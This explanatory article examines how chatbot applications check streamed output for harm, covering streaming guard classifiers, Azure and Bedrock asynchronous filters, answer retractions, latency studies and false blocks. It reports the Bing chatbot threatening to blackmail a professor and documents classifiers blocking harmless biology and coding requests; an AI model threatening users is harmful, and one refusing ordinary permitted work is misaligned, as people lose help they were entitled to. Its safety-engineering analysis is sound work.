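Models usually write faster than people read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is a little over five tokens per second. A model that writes 40 tokens per second finishes a 160-token answer in four seconds, but the answer takes about 30 seconds to read.

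Running the two-second checks one at a time delays the complete answer by 28 seconds but delays an average reader by only about four. A new ten-token piece appears every two seconds, and the reader needs 1.9 seconds to read it. The reader starts after 2.25 seconds, pauses for about a tenth of a second between pieces and finishes after 34 seconds, compared with about 30 without any check.

The first piece has no spare time for checking, but each later piece has more. The model wrote the last piece within the first four seconds, but the reader reaches it after about half a minute. An application could therefore use a fast check for the opening and a slower, more careful one for the rest. The slower check would rarely make the reader wait, provided that enough of the answer had already passed its checks.

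The calculation assumes someone who reads every word in order at a steady speed. A person who skips to the conclusion or wants to copy a finished block of code would notice much more of the 28 seconds. A program that needs the complete output would have to wait the full 28 seconds.

### Judging an unfinished answer

Checking early also means judging with less information. A filter for the word "cat" finds a match if the text so far ends in "cat", but the match disappears if the next piece begins with an "s". Frost's filter decides on the text it has, so it may block an answer that one more letter would have cleared. Likewise, an explanation of which cleaning products react together can look dangerous until the next sentence warns the reader never to mix them. *FreoStream* describes the lack of future text as a basic limitation of checkers that work on a stream.

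The most extreme approach is to check an answer one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-Stream to do this, which required finding the token at which each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it many times. They labeled a token unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model, shown only the text up to that token, also judged it unsafe. The second condition keeps a harmless opening from being labeled unsafe just because models tend to continue it badly. In use, the checker raises an alarm only after flagging two tokens in a row, so that one mistaken flag doesn't stop an answer.

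Checking an answer token by token is a little less accurate than checking it once it is finished. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of harmful answers caught. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 when it judged finished answers and 81.1 when it judged token by token. PGuard's developers tested the same two checkers on different benchmarks and found a similar gap, 86.6 against 83.0.

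A checker's memory of earlier text seems to matter more than the size of the pieces it checks. One version of PGuard scores each token using only the model's activations at that point, while others also keep a running summary of the earlier text. With one underlying model, the first version scored 79.5 and the best of the others scored 86.0, almost the same as the whole-answer checker.

#### Forecasting where an answer is heading

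StreamGuard instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are. A checker that looks for explicit harm may not flag "To build a bomb, first you must", but StreamGuard gives the fragment a high score because its likely continuations are harmful.

For training, the researchers cut answers off at many points and generated 16 continuations from each, four from each of four models. Qwen3Guard then scored every completed answer between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

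risk of the partial answer = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the partial answer alone, so it doesn't have to generate continuations when in use.

The researchers tested it on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. An alarm counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence.

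| Checker (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the harmful answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Zhao and colleagues report a lower detection rate of 86% for their checker, but they counted only alarms inside the marked sentence, while the StreamGuard test also counted earlier ones. In a separate test with harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

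Forecasting can block an answer for something the model would never have written, and a more cautious forecast does this more often. When trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, StreamGuard caught 95.1% of the harmful answers on time and missed only 3.8%, but its false-block rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

This test may be easier for both checkers than real use. In 91% of the answers, the first sentence is already harmful, so the results are weak evidence of how the checkers handle answers that start well and turn harmful later. Answers are also harder to judge when the model reasons before answering. On 569 such answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases.

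#### Sentences, tokens and whole answers compared

Yu and colleagues tested several checkers on the same partial answers from five benchmarks. They counted how many harmful answers each checker caught within the first two sentences, and how many safe answers it wrongly flagged at any point. The averages for four of the checkers are:

| Checker | Designed to judge | Caught within two sentences | False blocks |
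|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Growing answers, by sentence | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Growing answers, by token | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Finished answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | General use | 66.3% | 17.8% |

The high false-block rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen suggests that a checker that works well on finished answers won't necessarily work well on streamed ones. Training on partial text makes a large difference. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of harmful answers within two sentences on one benchmark, WildGuardTest. After they added partial answers to the training data, it caught 88.7%.

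But SentGuard's lead is smaller than the table suggests. The researchers built one of the five benchmarks, StreamSafe, from the same sources as SentGuard's training data. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard still catches far more than Qwen3Guard-Stream (90.7% against 77.8%), but their false-block rates are nearly equal, at 8.1% and 8.5%. The two sentences are also counted from the start of the answer, so the test again favours answers that are harmful from the beginning. The software also splits text at commas, so the two "sentences" may be parts of the same sentence.

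False blocks are a particular problem for any check that runs repeatedly, because a safe answer has to pass every time. If each of 16 checks wrongly failed 0.5% of safe text, and the errors were independent, the share of safe answers blocked would be

1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 7.7%

Successive checks look at much of the same text, so their errors aren't really independent. The calculation still shows how a small error rate can grow over a long answer. Error rates also vary widely between tests. SentGuard wrongly flagged 15.2% of safe answers on Safe-RLHF and 4.5% on WildGuardTest.

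Checkers raise fewer alarms in ordinary use than on safety benchmarks, which contain many borderline cases. In its developers' tests on harmless everyday material, PGuard flagged at most 0.24% of answers to simple written instructions but between 4.4% and 5.4% of answers from real chatbot conversations. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks token by token, flagged 0.12% and 1.9% of the same two sets, while the version that judges finished text flagged 0.46% and 3.9%. Checking token by token therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more false blocks. At a rate of 1.9%, an application that produces a million harmless chatbot answers a day would still block about 19,000 of them.

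### Rewriting text before the user sees it

A buffer also lets the application replace a bad passage instead of ending the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens of text. When the checker flags a passage, CARE deletes it, has the model reflect on the problem and try again up to five times, and shows the user only the final version.

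When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was tested on mostly harmful requests, the share of answers that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Answer quality also improved. The rewriting delayed answers by an average of 70 tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned first, which is about 1.8 and 2.5 seconds at 40 tokens per second. A false alarm also does less damage, since the user gets a slightly late and reworded answer instead of a refusal.

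## Showing the answer first and checking it afterwards

Every arrangement in the previous section keeps unchecked text in a hidden buffer. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, two cloud services that give developers access to language models, do this by default, but both also offer a mode that shows the text first and checks it afterwards.

### Azure's asynchronous filter

Azure OpenAI filters its models' output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers can add filters for known copyrighted text or code. In the default mode, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service collects part of the answer, filters it, and then either releases it or returns an error instead. The text therefore reaches the user in blocks, which some developers dislike. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK software toolkit, lists switching to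 the asynchronous filter as a fix that users have reported.

With the asynchronous filter, the steps are:

1. The service forwards each token as soon as the model produces it, with no verdict attached.
2. The filters check the text in the background.
3. From time to time, the service sends a message that contains verdicts but no new text. It gives the start and end of the passage the verdicts apply to, counted in characters, and a third position called check_offset, which marks how far the filters have finished.
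4. If a passage fails, the service sends the failing verdict and ends the stream.

Microsoft guarantees that the failure signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. One of its sample streams comes close to that limit. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives 991 characters of the answer before the stream stops. The first verdict message covers characters 65 to 1,056 and reports no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. The next covers the same range, reports protected text and ends the stream.

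Those 991 characters could also affect the customer's legal position. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims over what the models write, if they take specified precautions. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, the promise doesn't cover text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected after delivery. It covers code flagged late only if the customer complies with the licence the filter cites. These terms took effect in May 2024. In the default mode, the filter would block the recognised lyrics before anyone received them.

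Even in the default mode, if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and reports an error alongside the answer. An application that ignores this error will treat an unchecked answer as one that passed the filter.

When Zarfati announced the asynchronous filter in 2023, Microsoft limited it to approved customers with uses such as summarisation, search and code generation. It is now available to all customers. Microsoft recommends the default mode for applications that cannot remove text after showing it, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, as long as the application can redact text and has other safety controls.

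### Bedrock's asynchronous mode

Developers choose between Bedrock's two modes with a setting that AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists as "sync" or "async". The default, synchronous mode, holds each chunk until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, the service blocks later chunks once a scan finds inappropriate content, but the user keeps the chunks already sent. AWS's guide gives no equivalent of Microsoft's 1,000-character limit.

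The asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information. Masking replaces a detail such as a customer's phone number with a placeholder. This has to happen before the text is shown, because a placeholder sent later doesn't hide a number that is already on the screen. An assistant that handles customer records and relies on Bedrock for masking therefore has to use the synchronous mode.

The services also differ in how much detail they give the application about a failure. Azure's messages include character positions. The error format in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* includes the name of the check that blocked the text but no positions, so the application has to determine what to remove.

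### How much text gets out

The amount of text that reaches the user while a check runs depends on two quantities:

exposure = display rate × check latency

If a token averages four characters, a model writing 40 tokens per second displays 160 characters per second, or 320 during a two-second check. The text being checked is also on screen, so a service that checks text in chunks has a total exposure of one chunk plus the text that appears during the check. With NVIDIA's default chunk of 200 tokens, or about 800 characters, the total would be about 1,120 characters. Smaller chunks reduce the exposure but require more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents.

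A faster model increases exposure even if the check stays the same:

| Writing speed | Time to write 1,000 characters | Text shown during a 0.1 s check | Text shown during a 2 s check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 12.5 s | 8 characters | 160 characters |
| 40 tokens per second | 6.3 s | 16 characters | 320 characters |
| 160 tokens per second | 1.6 s | 64 characters | 1,280 characters |

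Azure's limit of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, or 188 words if a token is three quarters of a word. At 40 tokens per second, the model writes that much in 6.3 seconds, but an average adult needs about 47 seconds to read it.

The difference gives the application some time to act. If a harmful passage comes at the start of an answer and the signal arrives at the end of the 1,000-character window, someone who began reading at once has read about 25 words by then. If the passage begins 2,000 characters into the answer, the signal arrives within about 19 seconds and the reader would not reach the passage until about 95 seconds, so the application has more than a minute to remove it. As with the buffer, this works only for people who read in order.

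### Chatbots that deleted their answers

Some of the best-documented retractions come from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became widely known in January 2025. Li (2025) tested it for the German broadcaster DW in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* When asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, DeepSeek wrote a 662-word answer, deleted it seconds later and displayed "Let's talk about something else." It also deleted a 677-word answer about detention camps in Xinjiang and an 800-word answer about Tibet, each after about two seconds. Li advised users to save their answers quickly. The BBC's *Is China's AI tool DeepSeek as good as it seems?* describes the same behaviour.

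DeepSeek displayed the entire 662-word answer, which takes nearly three minutes to read at an average speed, before the text disappeared. If DeepSeek wrote at 40 tokens per second, it needed about 22 seconds, so a person reading along would have read fewer than 100 words by then. Anyone who took a screenshot could read the rest later.

A gap of two seconds after the last word suggests that a separate check examined the finished answer. Other deletions came sooner. When Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several names appeared and then the whole text vanished at the letters "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*. That looks more like a word filter running on the stream. Both explanations are inferences from what users saw on screen.

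Microsoft's Bing chatbot deleted messages in a similar way in February 2023. It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then the messages disappeared. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that Lazar recorded the screen and posted the video on Twitter. The video showed the threats to a much larger audience after they had been deleted from the chat.

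### What the application has to build

Ending the stream doesn't remove anything from the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications read the verdict messages and redact failed text themselves. To do this, an application must match the positions in each message to the text it has displayed. Azure counts these positions from the start of the prompt, not the answer. In both of Microsoft's sample streams, the answer begins about 30 characters later than the length of the user's question would suggest, so the application should read the starting point from the messages instead of calculating it. The positions are also coarse. For example, the failed range in the "Hey Jude" stream covers everything written so far, so the application would have to remove all of it.

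An application could also show unchecked text in grey and disable the copy button until check_offset has passed it, to show that the text might still change. Readers would still be able to take a screenshot.

The user also needs a notice. A user can't tell from DeepSeek's stock phrase whether the deleted answer was false, dangerous or merely forbidden, and could reasonably go on believing any part they had read. If the check found a factual error, the notice should identify the wrong statement and correct it. If the check found dangerous instructions, a general explanation is better, because repeating the instructions would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

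#### The conversation history

An answer deleted from the screen may remain in the conversation history. Most chat models store nothing between turns, so the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the failed answer is still there, it will be part of the model's input for the next one. DeepSeek may have worked this way. The NZ Herald reported that after an answer about the Uyghurs vanished, a user asked, "Are you sure?" The chatbot replied that it was confident of the information it had provided and gave a more detailed answer, which also vanished.

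Removing a failed answer from the conversation works better than adding a message that tells the model to ignore it. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, describe how outdated text keeps influencing a model's replies when users correct it by adding new messages. They built a chat program in which a language model rewrites the whole history when the user asks to change something earlier in it. In three example conversations, ordinary chat left an average of 581 tokens in the history, about 71% of them obsolete. The rewritten versions averaged 238 tokens and contained no obsolete text.

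Seventeen people also tried both versions, and they were more confident that the chatbot would follow their corrections when they could edit the history. Most worked in technology, and they corrected ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year, so the study doesn't test what happens after a failed safety check. Barry and Hines warn that an editable history makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for what the model does. An application can reduce this problem by keeping the deleted answer in a separate log that the model never reads and leaving a short note in the history to explain the gap.

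#### Programs that use the text

A program can act on an answer long before a person has read it. If an assistant's output goes straight into a tool that runs code or sends email, a window of 1,000 characters is far too long, because the tool may have finished by the time the signal arrives. In Microsoft's example of internal development tools, the filter may be suitable while a developer reads the suggested code, but not if the tool runs the code automatically.

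The application can stream the text to the person and make the program wait for the verdict. In the sample stream that passes Azure's filters, the model's "stop" message comes before the last verdict message, so a program that starts when it receives "stop" would start too early. The program also can't wait for check_offset to reach the end of the text, because the final value in that stream is 506 and the text runs to 571. It is safest to wait until the stream closes and start the program only if no failure or filter error has arrived. If the program starts before the verdict, the application needs a way to cancel it, and some actions, such as sending an email, may be impossible to cancel.

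### Whether a retraction works

Readers still remember a false statement after it is removed from the screen. Psychologists call the lasting effect of corrected information the continued-influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment, in which participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event. In a well-known version by Johnson and Seifert, the event was a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one withdrew this. According to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the flammable materials when they answered questions about the fire.

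To measure the effect, researchers compare people who read a false statement and its correction with people who read only the false statement and people who never saw it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction typically makes people rely on the false statement less, but often still more than people who never saw it. The group that never saw the statement corresponds to gating, and the corrected group corresponds to release-first checking with a retraction.

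Researchers describe the size of the remaining effect differently. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that retractions helped only slightly in many experiments and not at all in some. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a more favourable meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation, though not to zero. Their success depends partly on their timing, the credibility of the source and how often people have encountered the false claim. A single false sentence corrected within seconds should therefore be easier to undo than a rumour someone has heard for years.

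The effect also varies with the subject. The flammable materials explain the fire, and people may keep returning to them because withdrawing them leaves it without a cause. For false claims about a person, *Did he or didn't he?* cites some studies in which a withdrawn allegation continued to affect people's impressions and others in which it didn't. The effect can persist even when people are warned about it beforehand, so a label such as "this answer is still being checked" may help less than its designers hope.

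#### An experiment with a chatbot's own errors

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) directly tested corrections of a chatbot's errors. Its 120 participants each chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. During a conversation about health, Drew falsely said either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page, and rated their belief again.

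| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Trust in Drew afterwards | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell sharply in each group, by around 1.6 to 1.7 times the standard deviation of the change within the group, and the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Trust did depend on who made the correction. People who heard it from Drew rated Drew about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the other two groups did. One participant in the expert group concluded that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

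For a release-first application, this suggests that the same assistant should deliver the correction in the same conversation. This benefits the company that runs the assistant. Whether it benefits the user depends on how often the assistant is wrong, because a person who keeps trusting an unreliable assistant may believe its next error too.

The experiment can't show whether the corrections worked completely. Every participant saw the false statement and received a correction, so there was no comparison group that had never been misinformed. Drew's corrections were also much more thorough than an automatic notice would be. The chatbot asked for the person's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect. Replacing a paragraph with a stock phrase may be much less effective.

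#### Correcting an error before anyone acts on it

An application may not need to erase a false belief completely, because often it only has to stop the user from acting on it. Suppose an assistant states twice the correct dose of a medicine and a check finds the error six seconds later. The user is probably still reading, so a clear notice with the right dose will appear before they open the bottle. Even if they still partly remember the wrong number, the correct one is on the screen when they need it. Participants in the warehouse-fire experiments have no such help, since they must give explanations from memory.

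Sen and Lee's results give this reply some support, since a fall of nearly three points on a seven-point scale could easily change what someone does. But they measured beliefs, not actions, and *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* lists decision-making among the things retracted information continues to affect. The notice also has to reach the user in time. Someone who has closed the window, or has already forwarded the answer to a colleague, won't see it.

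Corrections do little when the problem isn't a false belief. A threat can frighten its reader immediately, and a stranger's home address is no longer private once someone has seen it. Working instructions for making a poison are dangerous because they are correct, and a person who wanted them has good reason to copy them before they are removed.

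## How waiting and blocking affect users of text assistants

When a correction would come too late, as with a threat or a leaked address, the application has to hold the answer until the check is passed. Users then have to wait, and some receive a worse answer or none.

### The 0.1, 1 and 10-second limits

Software designers usually judge delays against three limits, which the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen popularised in 1993. UChicago WebDev's *Week 4*, a set of university course notes, gives the standard version and credits it to Miller in 1968 and to Card and colleagues in 1991. Up to about 0.1 seconds, a system seems to react instantly. Up to about 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. Up to about 10 seconds, they stay focused on the exchange, and after that they want to do something else while they wait. The limits are advice on when an interface should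 show that it is busy and don't predict when people will give up.

*Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968) lists seventeen kinds of response that a person at a terminal might wait for and estimates an acceptable delay for each. A key press should register within 0.1 seconds, but loading the programs for a work session could take 15 seconds, or even a minute. Miller's main figure for conversation was two seconds, because people hold a problem in short-term memory while they wait. After about two seconds they become aware of waiting, which makes them more likely to forget something. A longer delay does less harm once they have finished a step, such as finding a telephone number before dialling it. By this reasoning, waiting for a check on a finished report would bother people less than waiting for the same check in the middle of a quick exchange.

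Miller also expected efficiency to drop suddenly at certain delays. For some tasks, a ten-second delay might be no better than a one-minute one, because the user is already thinking about something else by then. If so, shortening a verification check from a minute to 12 seconds would help users little, while shortening it from three seconds to one might help a lot.

Miller called these figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on practised users doing real work. A writer for Web Performance Calendar later reviewed the academic research on web delays and found that it cited Miller and Nielsen most often. The writer doubted that the numbers had much scientific basis.

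### An experiment with waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested longer delays on 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant completed three tasks of one type, either creation or advice, with help from a GPT-4o chatbot. The creation tasks included inventing a slogan and writing the missing middle of an article. The advice tasks included helping a coworker who couldn't focus at home and finding gaps in a memo that compared a promotion with a new job.

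The first token of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest followed at 25 tokens per second. The server started generating the text immediately but buffered it until the delay ended, much as a gated application buffers the first piece of an answer. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor and no message.

The length of the wait made no significant difference to how often people sent prompts, copied text or started a new chat. They did send more prompts for creation tasks than for advice tasks (6.20 against 5.14 on average, p = 0.004). Even in the slowest group, five or six prompts at 20 seconds each add up to only about two minutes of waiting, in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes.

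The delay did affect how people rated the answers.

| Delay | Participants | Noticed a delay | Thoughtfulness out of 7, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 79 | 26.6% | 5.76 (1.18) |
| 9 s | 80 | 66.3% | 6.09 (0.90) |
| 20 s | 81 | 81.5% | 6.11 (0.82) |

Delay had a significant overall effect on thoughtfulness ratings (F(2, 234) = 5.12, p = 0.007, partial η² = 0.037). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if delay had no effect, and the partial η² means that delay accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in ratings. The 2-second group gave lower ratings than the 9-second group (p = 0.008) and the 20-second group (p = 0.040).

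The effect on usefulness was a little weaker (F(2, 234) = 3.61, p = 0.028, partial η² = 0.032). The 9-second group gave an average rating of 6.44 and the 2-second group 6.19 (p = 0.021). No other difference between the delays was significant, although the paper's abstract says that the 2-second group found the answers less useful than both other groups did.

The effects are small, about 0.3 standard deviations each. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings of quality, which makes a chance result more likely. Under a strict correction for seven tests, the threshold would be about p = 0.007, so the usefulness result would fail and the thoughtfulness result would be borderline. The other five ratings, including trust, didn't vary significantly with delay, and neither did the six measures of workload, including frustration.

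Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive, while 14% suspected a technical problem. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice wondered whether the internet connection had dropped. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had changed how they used the assistant, for instance by putting more into each prompt.

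Delaying the first words from two seconds to nine didn't make people think less of the answers, which is good evidence that a wait of several seconds doesn't always spoil a text assistant. But the experiment included no delay under two seconds, so it can't show what users lose when a check turns an almost instant answer into a two-second one. The participants were also paid to finish, had no deadline and couldn't easily switch to a faster product. The same model wrote the answers for every group, so the higher ratings don't mean that the answers were better.

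Earlier studies that Tan and colleagues review found more drawbacks to waiting. In one experiment, adding half a second to every action in a data-visualisation tool led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. Other studies found more strain and frustration at waits of eight or nine seconds. Web search users, accustomed to near-instant results, notice delays above about a second and prefer the faster page even when the content is identical.

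### When users are free to leave

ChatGPT provides some evidence about how people respond to slow answers when they are free to leave. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router that sent difficult questions to slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Four months later, the company removed it for users of the free and $5-a-month plans. *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (WIRED, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users. It also quotes Chris Clark of OpenRouter, which provides access to AI models, as saying that showing "thinking dots for 20 seconds" isn't very engaging.

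OpenAI may have rolled back GPT-5's router for reasons other than delay. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that reasoning models cost more to run, and that the router had raised their use among free users from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. Some may have disliked the router's inconsistency more than the delay. The founder of an AI sales company told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

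The evidence from ChatGPT is therefore weak, but it concerns people who could close the window, some of whom faced waits of minutes. It would be risky to assume that users of a consumer chatbot will be as patient as Tan and colleagues' participants. People who use an assistant at work and have no obvious alternative may behave more like those participants.

The router also served as a safety measure, sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Free users lost this too. OpenAI justified the change by saying the faster default model now scored better on safety tests. A company that builds a safety measure into a slow feature may remove both when users object to the wait.

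### Checking while a model reasons

Users of reasoning models already wait much longer than most checks take. *Behold Mythos!* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 108 seconds to first token. A two-second check would lengthen that wait by less than 2%.

People might not notice a short check added to a long wait. Miller describes laboratory studies in which people compared the lengths of gaps between clicks. They could usually detect a difference of about 8% for gaps of two to four seconds, and roughly 10% to 15% for gaps of six to 30 seconds. A two-second check doubles a two-second wait, which anyone would notice, but it lengthens a 20-second wait by only 10%, which is close to the limit of what people could detect. The participants were concentrating on the gaps, so a user who is thinking about something else may notice even less.

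Whether a check can run during the reasoning depends on what it examines:

- A check on the user's request can start immediately and finish long before the answer begins.
- A check on the reasoning can run alongside it, as Interwhen does.
- A check on the answer can't start until the model has written some of it. With a two-second check, the first words of a 108-second answer would appear after about 110 seconds.

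The model might draft its answer while reasoning, and the application could check that draft early. But the final wording may differ, so the application would still have to check the final answer.

ChatGPT also has an "Answer now" button that ends the reasoning early. An application might run a ten-second check during a minute of reasoning so that the check adds no delay. If the user presses such a button after three seconds, the application must either make them wait another seven seconds or release the answer unchecked.

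### Text that arrives in bursts

Gating also changes how text arrives. AI SDK's troubleshooting page describes streaming from Azure as "slow and in big chunks". It suggests turning on the asynchronous filter or using a function that displays each word individually.

An application can smooth the text without removing the check by displaying each checked chunk gradually. Suppose a model writes 40 tokens per second and the application releases 200 at a time. A new chunk arrives every five seconds, and the application can spread its words over the next five so that the text appears steadily. The first words appear no sooner, and the last words of each chunk appear up to five seconds later than they could have. At an average reading speed, 200 tokens take about 38 seconds to read, so people who read every word wouldn't run out of text with or without smoothing. Smoothing does delay people who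 want to skim the answer or copy the end of it.

The complaint on AI SDK's page comes from developers, and it doesn't show how much bursts bother readers. Tan and colleagues didn't test this either, because they kept the streaming speed constant.

### Answers cut off midway

A checker can also stop an answer that the user has started reading. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers should handle this with Claude. The application receives a response marked as a refusal, either before any text or partway through. If the refusal comes partway through, Anthropic advises developers to discard the incomplete text, so the application may have to remove part of an answer that the user has already seen.

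The customer still pays for an answer that stops partway. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token prompt whose answer stops after 1,000 tokens costs 15 cents.

Developers can instead have a second model finish the answer. If the response is streamed, this model continues from the text written so far, so the user keeps what has already appeared. Because it doesn't receive the first model's reasoning, it may continue the argument differently than the first model would have. If the response isn't streamed, the second model starts from the beginning.

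Such interruptions can be common on long tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of lengthy tasks for AI agents, Fable 5's safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks, with the system switching to a weaker model partway through.

### False blocks

In the tests of streaming checkers described earlier, false-block rates ranged from well under 1% to more than 15%. False blocks also affect Fable 5, a widely used product whose classifiers look for requests and outputs related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set these classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and false blocks.

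That average conceals large differences between users. The table compares it with results that outside testers reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

| Where the classifiers triggered | Share blocked or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's collection of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
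| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The testers were measuring ability and had no harmful purpose, so from their point of view most of these blocks were false. A person who mainly writes emails might never be wrongly blocked, while a biologist could be wrongly blocked on almost every question.

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes an extreme case. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model on the first turn of essentially every session, even after a message such as "Hello". Something other than the greeting probably caused the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also examine stored memories, files and search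 results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If his files caused the switch, rewording the message wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately has its classifiers block. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only material in the margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

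Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said that perfecting the classifier before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Before the retraining, people with ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results got answers from a weaker model than the one they had chosen.

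### Rerouting to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. A weaker answer is usually much better for the user than a refusal. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when the testers counted every block as a failure.

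Users can still get worse results when a classifier stops Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 takes over. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch to a weaker model may not explain the whole gap. Rerouting also makes users wait longer for the first text, because that wait includes the attempt the classifier stopped.

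One block can affect the rest of a conversation. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back. Switching back may not work, since the flagged message is still in the history and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

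Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label each rerouted answer with the model that wrote it. At launch, Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model had done the work. Anthropic also weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI at launch, without telling the user.

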